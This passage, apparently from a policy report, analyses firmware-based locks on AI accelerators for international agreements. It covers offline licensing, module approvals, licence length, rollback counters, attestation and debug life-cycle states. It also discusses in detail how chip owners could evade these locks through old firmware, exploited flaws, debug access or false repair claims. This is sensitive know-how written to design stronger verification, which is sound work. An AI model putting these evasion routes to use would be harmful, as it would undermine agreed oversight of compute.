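Parties to an agreement would want to know what the firmware does. A state running American accelerators might worry about a hidden off-switch or a function that leaks its data. The other parties would want to confirm that the firmware contains the agreed limits. Petrie and Aarne expect firmware on a proprietary chip to be harder to audit than a dedicated processor with an open design, and encryption would make the audit harder still.

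The vendor could let inspectors read the source code in a secure room, compile it themselves and compare the result with the firmware that the accelerators attest to. Under key release, however, every inspector who sees the firmware could leak it, so inspection weakens the lock. Under co-signature, the parties could publish the firmware without letting anyone approve a start.

*Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft blog post (Bryankel, 2025), argues that open designs let outsiders verify a chip's security claims. L.O.C.K. follows this approach because its security depends on secret keys, not secret code. An accelerator might do something similar if its firmware were public and the module released only the encrypted settings for that chip. This would make the firmware easier to inspect, but the settings would have to be hard for the owner to reconstruct.

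### Adding encryption to a co-signature

Encryption can strengthen a co-signature if the owner has no readable copy of the firmware and the chip can get the content key only from the module. An owner who made the chip skip a signature check, for example by inducing a fault, would still lack the key to decrypt the firmware and would have to find a readable copy or write a replacement. Encryption also makes flaws in the code harder to look for, and Tschofenig and colleagues expect it to make attacks significantly harder to write.

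Both benefits shrink once the firmware leaks, but the co-signature still works. The parties should therefore assume the firmware will leak and make sure the lock would work without encryption. If the chip already contains the decryption key, or accepts unencrypted images, encryption gives the module no control and only makes inspection harder. In that case, signed firmware that all parties can read would be better.

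Key release without a co-signature makes the most sense for a chip that can import a key but cannot check the module's signature. It could give the parties some control until the firmware leaked, but only if the chip and the module already shared a secret wrapping key and the chip rejected old replies from the module.

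## Can existing accelerators be made to depend on a module by a firmware update?

The boot ROMs of accelerators already in data centres cannot be rewritten, so few of these accelerators could be made to require a co-signature or reject unencrypted images. The vendor can still change the signed firmware that runs after the boot ROM. An update could make this firmware request permission from a module and not run without it. This would not require new chips, but the boot ROM would still accept other releases signed by the vendor.

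### Petrie's offline licensing design

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes the most detailed public design. Because it was written for export controls, a government regulator issues the licences, and the design has to stop smugglers and unapproved buyers. It is called offline licensing because the accelerator can run for days between licences without any connection to the regulator.

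A licence is a small file with three entries: the number of clock cycles it permits, the identity of the chip it is for, and a licence number. Clock cycles are the regular ticks that pace a chip's circuits, and Petrie's example permits 10^15 of them. The regulator signs the file. Once secure boot has finished, the firmware works like this:

1. It looks for an unused licence in memory that keeps its contents without power. The owner can store several there, so that the chip doesn't have to stop and wait for the next one.
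2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the licence number is higher than any the chip has used before, and that the allowance is reasonable (not negative, for example). It then verifies the signature with the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware file.
3. If a licence passes, the firmware records its number in secure memory and adds the allowance to a usage meter. If none passes, it reports an error, requests a licence and refuses to compute.
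4. While the chip runs, the meter counts down. At zero the firmware halts the chip and goes back to step 1.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they track running time closely. Counting cycles also means that an owner who halves the clock speed gets no more computation from the licence, even though it lasts twice as long. An owner might instead interfere with the wires that feed the meter, so Petrie proposes comparing several readings, such as those of different clocks on the chip, and cancelling the rest of the allowance if they disagree.

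The firmware also has to read the meter often. If it read the meter only when a program requested memory, an owner could write a program that requests all its memory at the start and then computes for weeks. Petrie recommends tying the check to an operation that happens frequently and is hard to disable. The right operation depends on chip details that vendors don't publish.

Turning the chip off destroys whatever is left of the current licence. To preserve the remainder, the chip would need memory that it can rewrite but the owner can't. If the owner could rewrite that memory, they could copy the licence while it was full and restore the copy whenever it ran low.

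For chips that cannot safely record used licences, Petrie offers the request-and-reply variant mentioned earlier, in which the chip needs a signed reply to a new random number each time it starts. If the regulator has already authorised the chip, its server can sign the request at once. The chip then runs for a set number of operations before it has to send another request. This is more complicated than reading a stored file, but the chip no longer needs a trustworthy record of the licences it has used.

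NVIDIA's product brief for one version of the H100 lists code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation. Petrie infers from this that the H100 has the essential features, firmware verification and secure memory. Rollback protection implies secure memory because the chip must store the minimum allowed firmware version somewhere safe. The amount of that memory free for licences is unknown.

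The inference is also weak because the brief attributes these functions to the external security chip, which checks the firmware in the board's flash. A permission check would fit most naturally in the GPU System Processor's firmware, which comes from the server's driver and never passes through the external chip. The brief is therefore poor evidence that the H100 would reject an older copy of that firmware.

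### Issuing the licences from a module on site

A module could replace the distant regulator with little change to the firmware, because the accelerator checks who signed a licence, not where it came from. The update would contain a public key the parties had agreed on. The request-and-reply variant suits a module best, since a device in the same building can reply within a second.

The exchange would follow the fresh-approval protocol described earlier, except that the updated firmware, not the boot ROM, would send the request and check the reply. When half the allowance was gone, the firmware would send a new request with a new nonce.

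With a nonce, the chip accepts only the reply to its latest request, so an owner cannot save licences for a time when the regulator stops issuing them, a problem Petrie calls stockpiling. Without a nonce, ten unused licences of 6.6 days each would keep a chip running for 66 days. Petrie proposes that regulators require attestation that the owner has used the old licences before they issue more.

A module on site also needs authority from the parties. Suppose that authority lasts 30 days, and the module licenses each accelerator for one hour at a time. If the parties withdraw their permission and the owner has cut the module's connection to the outside, the module will keep issuing licences until the 30 days are over. The short licences speed up a shutdown only when the module can detect the reason for it by itself, such as someone opening its enclosure or a site using up its total allowance.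 For a faster response to a political decision, the parties would have to renew the module's authority more often or keep inspectors beside it.

Who may sign licences is a separate choice. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two-thirds. If two of three regulators must sign, a thief with one stolen key can't forge a licence, and one hostile regulator can't block a licence. Two rival states alone can't have both protections, because one stolen key is enough to forge a licence if either state may sign, and each state has a veto if both must sign.

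### Why a check at start-up is not enough

A permission check that runs only at start-up does little to restrain an owner who never turns the chips off. Data-centre servers can run for months, and interruptions in large training jobs suggest that few chips would have to restart. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. Even if each interruption had forced a different GPU to restart, more than 97% of the GPUs would have kept running without a new check. An owner planning to leave an agreement could start every accelerator with permission before leaving, and at that rate would lose only about 54 of 16,384 chips a week.

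If an accelerator runs on an allowance that expires, its owner can't keep it running indefinitely by blocking the module's messages, because that only prevents renewal. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) says that offline licensing does not imply a power to shut chips down remotely at will, and it does not advocate such a power. An expiring allowance gives some reassurance to a state that fears sudden coercion, because the state knows its accelerators will run at least until their current allowance ends.

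The chip does not have to stop abruptly. CNAS describes a chip that either slows down or turns off when its licence runs out. The firmware could also warn the server in advance, so that a training job could save its progress first. The lock works only if a slowed chip is too slow to be useful and no setting under the owner's control can restore its speed.

### How long a licence should last

At 1.755 GHz, the boost clock of the H100's PCIe version, Petrie's example licence lasts

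10^15 ÷ (1.755 × 10^9 per second) ≈ 570,000 seconds ≈ 6.6 days.

If the chip records each licence by setting one fuse bit and has 100 bits to spare, the bits run out after 660 days. Restarts use them up faster because the chip loses its remaining allowance when the power goes off. Every start uses at least one bit, so 100 bits allow at most 100 starts, however long each licence is. A chip that restarted every week for maintenance would run out of bits in under two years, even with licences of several months.

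Longer licences use fewer fuses and need fewer renewals, but they leave the owner with more computing time after a refusal. The table shows how much for 16,000 accelerators if the owner leaves the agreement just after renewing every licence. For comparison, Meta used about 31 million GPU-hours to train the largest Llama 3.1 model.

| Licence length | Renewals per day for 16,000 chips | Fuse bits per chip for five years, without restarts | Computing left after a refusal, in GPU-hours | Share of the Llama 3.1 training run |
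|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 384,000 | 43,800 | 16,000 | 0.05% |
| 1 day | 16,000 | 1,825 | 384,000 | 1% |
| 6.6 days | 2,400 | 277 | 2.5 million | 8% |
| 30 days | 530 | 61 | 11.5 million | 37% |
| 90 days | 180 | 21 | 34.6 million | 112% |

A state with 90-day licences could leave the agreement and still complete a training run of that size. Licences of a day or less would leave it almost no time to train, but a chip could not plausibly have enough spare fuses to record that many licences. Daily licences therefore need a nonce or some other secure memory.

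Renewing licences takes little computation. Even hourly licences for 16,000 chips require fewer than five signatures a second, which a few modules could produce. The consequences of a module failing to respond limit how short licences can be more than the signing load does.

### False refusals and broken modules

A large training job usually keeps all its accelerators in step, so if one halts, the whole job stops until the operators replace the chip and reload the last saved state. Suppose 16,000 chips each renew once a day, and one renewal in 10,000 fails when it should succeed. The job then stops 1.6 times a day, and if each stop lasts half an hour, the site loses 3.3% of its computing time. At one failure in 100,000, the loss is 0.33%.

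Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers would accept a cost increase from a guarantee system of 1–2% in typical scenarios, 5% if regulations demand it and perhaps 20% with support from top leaders. By that standard, one failure in 10,000 is too many for ordinary commercial use, though it might be acceptable under an agreement between states. Operators already deal with failures, and Meta's 419 interruptions averaged nearly eight a day.

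Most false refusals need not stop the accelerator if its firmware sends each request halfway through the allowance, which leaves time to try again. A lost message or a restarting module would then cause no interruption. Only failures that last until the allowance runs out would stop the accelerator, such as a dead module or a chip missing from the module's list after a repair.

An accelerator that gets no reply can't distinguish a broken module from one that the owner has disconnected to hide a refusal. Any time the chip is allowed to run without a working module is therefore also time it can run without permission. If replacing a module takes three days, six-day licences renewed at the halfway point would always leave enough time, but a shutdown would take between three and six days.

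Spare modules are a better remedy than longer licences. If a second module on site can approve the same chips, the allowance has to cover only the time it takes to switch over, which might be minutes. Spares don't help against a fault that all the modules share, such as an expired certificate or a mistake in a software update. Such a fault could halt every accelerator at a site, or in a country, within one licence period. The parties would want to test each update on a few hundred accelerators first and agree in advance who can sign an emergency licence and how quickly.

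Another drawback is that a state whose chips stop because of a bug may well conclude that its rival caused the failure. A log that both sides can read would help establish the cause, provided the accelerators sign their requests and the module signs its refusals and the reasons for them.

### Getting the update onto chips already sold

Only the vendor can produce this update, because the accelerator rejects firmware without the vendor's signature. The owner then has to install it. If a GPU's main firmware comes with the driver, a company can install the update on thousands of servers at once, like any other software, so the obstacle is that the owner may be unwilling.

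Petrie proposes that governments require the update by law where they can. Where they can't, they could make installing the update a condition for buying more chips without special scrutiny, and the vendor could make it a condition of the warranty. New chips are easier, since the factory can load the new firmware and raise the minimum version before delivery. In an agreement between states, each government would have to make its own companies install the update, and the other governments would want proof of installation.

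Attestation can supply much of that proof, since it identifies the firmware release a chip has loaded. Petrie would also want the attestation report to show the minimum version stored in the chip, and would ask the vendor to add this if it is missing. Without that check, a chip that runs the new firmware on the day of the inspection might run an older release a week later.

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service already does part of this work. It installs a small program on each server, which sends data about the GPUs to NVIDIA's cloud. NVIDIA says that the service is generally available and that it uses signed reports and reference files to confirm a GPU's integrity. The service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, out of the millions the company has sold. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI accelerators)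 outside the United States to use the service. The stated purpose is to let them prove the identity and location of their chips in American export-control audits.

With some additions, the same reports could show which of these companies had installed a licensing update, but they could not cover undeclared chips. An accelerator that left the supply chain before the agreement, and that its owner never connects to NVIDIA's service, would keep its old firmware and need no licence. Finding such chips would require sales records and inspections.

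### What the vendor could take away again

The lock lasts only as long as the vendor keeps the permission check in its firmware. NVIDIA publishes new data-centre drivers several times a year, each with its own copy of the GPU System Processor's firmware. If one release left out the check, by mistake or on purpose, every owner could install it, and the chips would accept it because it had a genuine signature and a new version number. The module could not block this firmware, which would never send it a request.

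In 2021, NVIDIA limited how fast its GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card for gamers, could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks, it accidentally published a driver for developers that removed the limit in some configurations. A vendor would presumably take more care with firmware that enforces a treaty, because much more is at stake. But one bad release would be enough to undo the restriction, and the owner could keep a copy.

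The parties can reduce this risk by testing each release before the vendor publishes it. A basic test, removing the module and seeing whether the accelerator stops on time, is easy. Establishing that the firmware contains no hidden way to skip the check is much harder, because the parties would need the source code and a way to confirm that it matches the signed file. Unless the boot ROM also requires a co-signature, they can't stop the vendor from publishing a release that fails the test.

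The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) describes a design that avoids some of this dependence on the vendor by putting the rules on a separate secure processor, with compliance firmware that several parties control and periodically renew. This works for hardware designed around such a processor, but on existing accelerators only the vendor can write the chip firmware needed to carry out that processor's commands.

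Petrie would have the regulator decide on and sign the licences, and the vendor's servers would only pass them on, because a chip-maker that has to refuse licences to its own customers has a conflict of interest.

### Whether any vendor has built it

In 2024 Petrie guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a robust version six, and that offline licensing could reach new and existing chips within a year. No accelerator maker appears to have announced such a system since. In 2025 O'Gara and colleagues still described offline licensing as a future measure.

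Rohlf (2024), a security engineer's critique of these proposals, notes that Intel has tried using licences to switch hardware functions on and off in commercial products. NVIDIA runs licence servers for its vGPU software, which divides a GPU among several virtual machines and slows down any that lack a licence. But an owner can use the GPU without that software, so the licence does not control the chip.

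Fleet Intelligence does not control it either. When NVIDIA announced the software in December 2025, it said that customers would choose whether to install it and that the software could only read data, not change how a GPU works. NVIDIA also said that its GPUs contain no kill switches. A licensing update would be hard to reconcile with that statement, even if the owner had agreed to the update.

The obstacle may be more commercial than technical. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require location checks on advanced AI chips, and its toughest version would make a GPU signal its location whenever it comes online. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026), a summary of reporting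 by MIT Technology Review, Congressman Bill Foster said that NVIDIA representatives had told him the company could do it. This is one politician's account of conversations with no written record, and reporting a location is easier than enforcing a licence. Still, it suggests that an industry's public statements are a poor guide to what its engineers could build if the law required it.

### Is a quick version worth having?

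Petrie describes a firmware update as a partial solution that physical attacks could defeat, and hopes that attacking thousands of chips would be unreliable or very expensive. In January 2024, CNAS similarly proposed shipping early licences by firmware update as an extra precaution while leading firms spend 18 months to four years developing adequate hardware security. Its December paper was more cautious. It recommended starting with location checks and warned that rushed mechanisms might force a bad choice between security and usability.

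Rohlf doubts that a software or firmware version would last. A state could extract the firmware and search it for flaws, or steal the source code. Much low-level code is written in C, where memory errors are common, and one such error might let the owner run their own instructions and skip the licence check. The same attack would then work on every chip with that firmware, at almost no extra cost per chip. Rohlf concludes that the implementation would have to be nearly perfect and that, at a minimum, attacking the thousandth chip should cost as much as attacking the first. The firmware of NVIDIA's GPU System Processor runs to tens of megabytes, which leaves a lot of room for errors.

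Expiring licences make a flaw easier to repair, but only if the chip's owner hasn't already used it to disable the licence check. Once the vendor has fixed the flaw, the module can refuse to renew the licence of any chip that still runs the old release, so its owner has to update or stop using the chip. CNAS counts this forced updating among the benefits of offline licensing. An owner who has already disabled the check no longer needs renewals and can ignore the update. Rohlf makes the related point that patching is harder when the device is in an adversary's hands.

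So the disagreement is largely about who finds the flaws first. A state could search for them secretly for years and use what it found only when it left the agreement, when no patch could reach its chips. A quick firmware lock would at best delay such a state. It is more useful against a company or smuggler with fewer experts, and against a state that wants to stay in the agreement and would have to hide its tampering from inspectors at every visit.

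Petrie's suggestions would improve the odds somewhat. They include having researchers with no ties to the vendor attack the system before its release, and paying rewards to anyone who reports a flaw privately. The vendor might pay for the rewards, which would give it a reason to be careful. Such testing takes time, and the parties would have to repeat it for each major release. Six months therefore seems a more realistic estimate for firmware that works than for firmware that has survived a serious attempt to break it.

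## Can an owner return to older firmware?

After the vendor adds a permission check to its firmware, an owner can avoid it most easily by running the previous release. The owner can keep a copy of every release they have installed, and each copy still has the vendor's genuine signature.

That signature never expires by itself. The check uses only the file, the signature and the public key. None of these changes, so the result will be the same in ten years as it is today. An expiry date inside the file would help only if the accelerator had a clock that the owner couldn't set back. NVIDIA's *Ratcheting*, a guide to rollback protection on the company's automotive chips, explains that obsolete releases still pass secure boot, so the chip needs a separate check on their age.

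A flawed release causes the same problem. Suppose the first release with the permission check has a mistake that lets the owner skip the check, and the vendor fixes the mistake a month later. The fix doesn't change the flawed file, and Petrie warns that owners could keep exploiting such a file indefinitely on chips they last updated before that file was released.

### An example with four releases

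With rollback protection, a chip starts a firmware release only if the release's security version number is at least the minimum stored in the chip's fuses. Customers normally see a different version number. Several releases can share one security version number if the later ones fix no security problem.

| Release | v | Permission check | Chip A (m = 4) | Chip B (m = 5) | Chip C (m = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
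| Before the agreement | 4 | None | Starts | Refuses | Refuses |
| First lock | 5 | Has a flaw that lets the owner skip it | Starts | Starts | Refuses |
| Repair | 6 | Works | Starts | Starts | Starts |
| New features | 6 | Works | Starts | Starts | Starts |

All three chips may be running the newest release on the day of an inspection, but the owner can later return chip B to the flawed release and chip A to firmware that never contacts the module. Only chip C must keep running firmware with a working check. If 2% of 16,000 accelerators were like chip A, the owner could run those 320 without permission at any time.

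The vendor also has to number its releases correctly. If it had published the repair as version 5, no chip could accept the repair and refuse the flawed release. If someone finds a flaw in the repair, all three chips are exposed until the vendor publishes version 7 and each chip stores 7 as its minimum.

### Caliptra's counters and their limits

Caliptra stores the minimum version for its own firmware in 128 fuses. The minimum is the number of burnt fuses, so burning a fourth fuse raises it from 3 to 4. An ordinary binary number would not work, because going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) would mean clearing two burnt fuses, which is impossible. The 128 fuses allow 128 increases, enough for one a month for more than ten years.

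CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* describes the counters for other firmware. The signed list of permitted images has 128 fuses of its own, plus a field that caps the version number a list may have. The cap should keep one mistaken release from using up the counter. Chip-makers can also add a 32-fuse counter for each part, such as the firmware of one processor.

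For these smaller counters, CHIPS Alliance recommends using three fuses per step and counting the step as set if any of them reads as 1. The extra fuses protect against one failing to burn, which is far more likely than an unburnt fuse turning into a 1. With three fuses per step, 32 fuses allow only ten increases, and the specification's sample configuration uses eight. At four security fixes a year, eight steps would last two years.

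NVIDIA's automotive chips add two fuse counters to get the minimum version of early start-up firmware they will accept. The factory writes the first counter once, as a binary number, so its seven fuses can hold any value up to 127. Updates in the field raise the second counter by burning one fuse per step, up to 32.

A full counter still blocks releases numbered below its maximum, but it can't block one later release while allowing another. A flawed release numbered at the maximum would therefore remain usable for the rest of the chip's life. CHIPS Alliance expects counters to fill up rarely, because a new release need not raise the minimum. Under an agreement, the minimum might rise more often, since any newly discovered way around the permission check would justify an increase.

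The way the minimum version increases depends on the firmware. For Caliptra's own firmware and the signed list, starting a release with a higher number raises the minimum to that number. For an individual part, the release includes the new minimum separately from its version number. A part at version 10 can therefore leave the minimum at 7, which lets the owner return to versions 7, 8 and 9.

Only the boot ROM of Caliptra's companion controller burns these fuses, after Caliptra has authenticated the release and before any replaceable code runs. An owner who breaks into the running firmware therefore can't use it to tamper with the counters. A power failure during burning can't lower the minimum, and transferring the chip to a new owner doesn't reset it. But a chip that never loads the new release keeps its old minimum.

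Once someone burns the fuse that disables rollback protection, neither Caliptra nor its companion rejects old firmware, and the counters stop rising. The fuse exists for development and manufacturing. CHIPS Alliance says factories must never burn it on production chips and the ROM should check for this, which suggests the ROM does not yet do so.

### Why vendors hesitate to raise the minimum

Raising the minimum is permanent. If a release raises it by mistake, the only remedy is another release with a number at least as high.

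Customers often have legitimate reasons to return to older firmware. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that firmware 1.6.0 for its Hopper boards can make a GPU lose its connection to the server during start-up in one security mode, and recommends 1.7.0 instead. If a new release had a fault like this and had already raised the minimum allowed version, customers could not return to the previous release while waiting for a fix.

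Installing firmware on the GPU tray of a DGX H100 server takes about 12 minutes, according to NVIDIA's *Version 25.12.2*. Testing a release with a company's own software takes much longer, so operators of large fleets tend to install updates in stages and run old and new firmware side by side for a while. If the factory has already raised the minimum firmware version on a replacement GPU, that GPU might be unable to run the release that the rest of the fleet still uses.

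Backup copies are another reason to be cautious about raising the minimum version. Many devices keep a second firmware image to start from if the first is damaged, and raising the minimum above the backup's version makes the backup useless. NVIDIA's automotive chips avoid this by raising the minimum only to the older of the two copies' versions. They also postpone the change if the voltage or temperature is unsuitable. In the field, they make no change unless the manufacturer that bought the chip has opted in by burning a separate fuse, which NVIDIA's *Version Control and Anti-Rollback* (2026) still lists. An inspector who found a low minimum on an updated chip with a similar design therefore could not assume that the owner had cheated.

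Under an agreement between rival states, a state that fears a hostile update would also want to be able to return to the last release its own experts inspected. Each increase in the minimum version removes that option and leaves the state dependent on whatever the vendor publishes next. The parties could wait until every state has inspected a release before raising the minimum to it, but the known flaw in the older firmware would remain exploitable in the meantime.

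### What NVIDIA allows

NVIDIA does not appear to have published a general rollback policy for its data-centre GPUs. The most relevant public statement is a note in the compatibility matrix that NVIDIA does not support downgrading Hopper systems in "Secure AI" use from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier. "Secure AI" use involves the confidential modes.

The note gives no reason and doesn't mention fuses. "Not supported" could mean that the hardware refuses the older firmware, or only that NVIDIA won't help a customer who installs it. An agreement would depend on which is true, so the parties would have to ask NVIDIA or test the hardware themselves.

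If the hardware does refuse, NVIDIA has already made an irreversible change to customers' accelerators. But the note covers the firmware package for the GPU board, not the driver, which has a separate column in the matrix, so it doesn't establish that a Hopper GPU would reject the GPU System Processor firmware in an older driver.

In other documents, NVIDIA treats downgrades as ordinary maintenance. Its update guide for H100 servers has a chapter on forcing a downgrade. *GB200 NVL Update Examples* covers a rack system that combines Blackwell GPUs with NVIDIA CPUs. The system's compute trays reject older packages unless an administrator overrides the refusal, and its switch trays accept them by default. Because an administrator can override it, the refusal prevents accidental downgrades but doesn't stop an owner who wants one. NVIDIA doesn't say whether the override would get past a minimum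 version set in the fuses, though it presumably would not.

Some individual parts also have firmware updates that cannot be reversed. On the DGX B200, the retimers, which clean up signals between components, cannot return to older firmware after the July 2026 bundle. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* calls this a design limitation and says that the retimer's version is the same in the earlier bundles. NVIDIA's *Networking ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes* likewise rule out returning a network card to firmware from before an April release. Neither part is likely to be able to bypass a permission check on the GPU, but the restrictions suggest that data-centre customers will tolerate some limits on returning to older firmware.

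### Parts with separate version numbers

One package number can cover many pieces of firmware. In the December 2025 release for the DGX H100, GPU tray package 1.8.1 contains separately versioned firmware for seven kinds of component: the GPUs (their start-up firmware), the switch chips, the external security chips, a management controller, a reprogrammable logic chip, a PCIe switch and the retimers. By the time of NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2*, only the management controller's version had changed. NVIDIA's example inventory for a GB200 compute tray has 23 entries.

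That inventory includes external security chips for the CPUs, management controllers and logic chips, but none for the four GPUs. If it is complete, only the GPUs themselves could block their old firmware on these trays.

With so many parts, an owner could try combining a new release of one with an old release of another. The parties would need to set a minimum version for every piece of firmware that can start the GPU's processors or replace the permission check. On Hopper, that means at least the Foundation Security Processor's firmware, the first mutable code and the GPU System Processor's main firmware. The retimers probably don't need one.

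Whether an owner can return to older firmware also depends on which code compares the version numbers. On NVIDIA's automotive chips, the program that loads the early start-up firmware first checks that firmware's version. Firmware for NVIDIA's Falcon microcontrollers, which are also used in its GPUs, checks its own version against the fuses after it has started, and NVIDIA describes a check by the loader as still "to be determined". A self-check can block an old release only if that release already contains the check. NVIDIA has not said which method its data-centre GPUs use.

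Caliptra handles many parts more simply, with one signed list that can describe up to 127 images and has a single version number. Raising the minimum version blocks every older list and the old firmware combinations it permitted. A treaty body would do best to rely on the counter that sets this minimum. A flaw in any part would use up one of the counter's steps, but it has 128.

The counters for individual parts are optional and easier to get wrong. If a part has no counter, the controller logs a warning and skips that part's check. If the release contains no table of part versions, the controller skips the checks for all parts.

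### Recovery images and chips that nobody has updated

A board can hold old firmware in its backup slot even when the active slot is up to date. In a 2023 update for DGX H100 servers, NVIDIA enabled the external security chip's background copying, which replaces the old firmware in the backup slot. The owner can still keep the old file on any computer, so returning to it depends on whether the accelerator would still accept it, including through its recovery path.

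The parties could safely exempt an old recovery image from the permission check and minimum version if it can only fetch newer firmware. If the image can also run workloads on the GPU, it must meet the same requirements as any other release.

Accelerators that nobody has updated are harder to deal with. A chip that its owner hid before the agreement began keeps a minimum firmware version low enough to permit unlocked releases, and the vendor can't raise it remotely. The sooner the vendor starts raising the minimum in the factory, the fewer unrestricted chips there will be.

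Even an owner who wants to comply may briefly need an older release. According to NVIDIA, DGX B200 GPUs with early start-up firmware may fail to update directly to the newest versions and have to install an intermediate one first. An agreement that permitted only the newest release could leave such accelerators unable to update. The module could approve the intermediate release for an hour, which is long enough to finish the update but not to do much training.

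### Would a fresh approval of the exact image be enough?

If the module approves each start for a specific firmware hash, it can refuse an old release without burning any fuses. Whether this works depends on what the accelerator checks before it runs any firmware.

| What the accelerator requires | Can the parties stop an old release? | What they still need |
|---|---|---|
| Its boot ROM demands a fresh approval naming the exact images | Yes, whatever minimum the chip stores | A module that nobody can return to an older list of approved releases |
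| Its boot ROM demands the treaty body's signature on each release | Only if the treaty body never signed it | A higher minimum whenever a signed release proves flawed |
| Its boot ROM demands only the vendor's signature, and newer firmware asks the module for permission | No, if the old release doesn't ask | Rollback protection on the accelerator |

The top row describes chips that a vendor would have to design for this purpose. On these chips, the version counters are a backup in case the module fails or someone steals its key. The approval has to cover all the firmware, for example by including the hash of a signed list, because an approved first image could otherwise load an old second one.

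An owner might also target the module's memory, because restoring it to last year's state would bring back last year's list of approved releases. The module therefore needs its own counter that cannot go down, and the parties should raise it each time they remove a release from the list.

Accelerators already in use belong in the bottom row unless their boot ROMs have undocumented options. The module might detect that a registered accelerator has stopped renewing its licence, but the owner can say that the chip is switched off or broken. For these accelerators, only the minimum version set in the fuses keeps the old firmware from starting.

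Caliptra has one other defence, which protects secrets instead of blocking the old release. It gives firmware at version v a key K_v, and anyone with that key can calculate the key for the version below:

K_(v−1) = KDF(K_v)

The function works in only one direction, so version 6 can read data that version 5 encrypted, but version 5 can't read data encrypted for version 6. If an accelerator needed certain settings to work properly, the parties could encrypt them for version 6 so that earlier releases couldn't read them. An old release that works without those settings would still run.

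### Proving that the minimum went up

Inspectors need to know the minimum firmware version stored on each accelerator as well as the version it is running. The minimum can't go down, so after one valid report inspectors know the chip will refuse any release below it, unless the owner tampers with the fuses or turns the check off.

According to CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra's boot ROM hashes several settings at start-up for attestation, including the firmware's version, the minimum version set in the fuses and the fuse that disables the version check. If someone has burnt the disabling fuse, the ROM records the minimum as zero. The minimum has only 129 possible values (0 to 128), so an inspector who knows the other inputs can find it by calculating the hash for each value and seeing which one matches.

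The key that signs these reports also depends on the measurements, so the same chip uses different keys with versions 5 and 6. An owner who extracted the key while running the flawed version 5 should therefore not be able to use it to fake a report that the chip is running version 6.

NVIDIA provides some of the same evidence. Its interface for requesting signed measurements accepts a nonce, and the external security chips in its switch trays report a hash of the rollback fuses. NVIDIA warns that a firmware update can change the position of each value, so inspectors need the reference file for the right release. For a GPU, they would also need NVIDIA to explain how its fuse measurements correspond to minimum versions. It would be better for the report to give the minimum version as a plain number.

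The parties could make this proof a condition of every licence. The module would require a new report before each renewal and would not renew the licence of any accelerator whose minimum firmware version was too low. The parties could then check every registered chip without a site visit.

Inspectors could also watch the owner try to start a random sample of accelerators with an old firmware release. It would be sensible to try one spare accelerator first, in case a failed attempt leaves it needing repair. The test would work even on accelerators whose reports omit the minimum, and it would show whether NVIDIA's note about Hopper describes a hardware limit or only a limit in NVIDIA's customer support.

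## What can be done through debug interfaces and induced faults?

Signatures and minimum version numbers control which firmware an accelerator loads. An owner may not need different firmware if they can change the chip's memory while it runs or disturb the chip so that a check gives the wrong answer.

### Why chips have debug access

Chip-makers build test and debug circuits into every complex chip so that they can find manufacturing defects and later work out why a chip has failed. An engineer can typically use these circuits to stop a processor, read and change its registers and memory, and then let it continue.

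Secure boot offers little protection against debug access, because the chip checks firmware at load time and a debugger can change the firmware or its data afterwards. *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (2026), a study of a small microcontroller, found that debug access exposed the processor's complete state without defeating the signature check. It concluded that redundant protection has to extend from the stored setting to the register that grants access.

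The benefit of debug access to an owner depends on how the accelerator is locked. If the firmware keeps its allowance in ordinary memory, the owner could raise the allowance with a debugger. If the external module releases a key that decrypts the firmware, the owner could copy the decrypted firmware, which might then run on other chips. A co-signature check in the boot ROM controls whether the accelerator starts, but it protects a running accelerator only if opening the debug port also stops the accelerator from computing.

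### Life-cycle states

Chip-makers restrict debug access by giving each chip a life-cycle state, stored in fuses. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes states that allow or block debug access as the chip moves through the factory and into use.

| State | Debug access | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Test, unlocked | Open | Find out whether the chip works |
| Test, locked | Closed | Protect the chip between tests |
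| Manufacturing | Open | Install the device secret and other fuse values |
| Production | Closed, unless the chip accepts a signed unlock | Normal use |
| End of production | Closed | Normal use, with no debugging in the field |
| Return for repair | Open | Diagnose a chip that has failed |
| Scrap | Closed | Retire the chip |

Each change of state burns fuses, so an owner cannot move a production chip back to a test state. Some changes also need a secret code. According to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation*, entering the repair state is one of these changes, and the chip burns the new state into its fuses only after receiving the correct code.

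According to OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle*, the unlock code that first activates a new chip is the same for every device. Leaking that code should do little harm, because a chip fresh from the factory holds no secrets yet. A shared repair code would be much more dangerous, since one leak could unlock every accelerator in use.

An arms-control agreement would have to watch the return-for-repair state most closely. One-way fuses don't block it, because it comes after production. An owner could report a working accelerator as faulty, have it unlocked, and keep using it. The parties could require that a chip entering this state permanently lose the ability to run large workloads, though engineers could still examine it. They could also move every accelerator to the end-of-production state before delivery. In OpenTitan's design, a chip in that state can never enter the repair state, so the vendor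 would lose its best means of diagnosing an expensive failure.

### How a debug token works

A debug token temporarily opens debug access without changing the chip's life-cycle state. The device first describes itself. For the external security chips in its switch trays, NVIDIA lists an 8-byte serial number, a 16-byte nonce and the firmware version. The vendor signs a token for that description, and someone installs it on the device. If the device checks all these fields, the token works only on that device and for that nonce.

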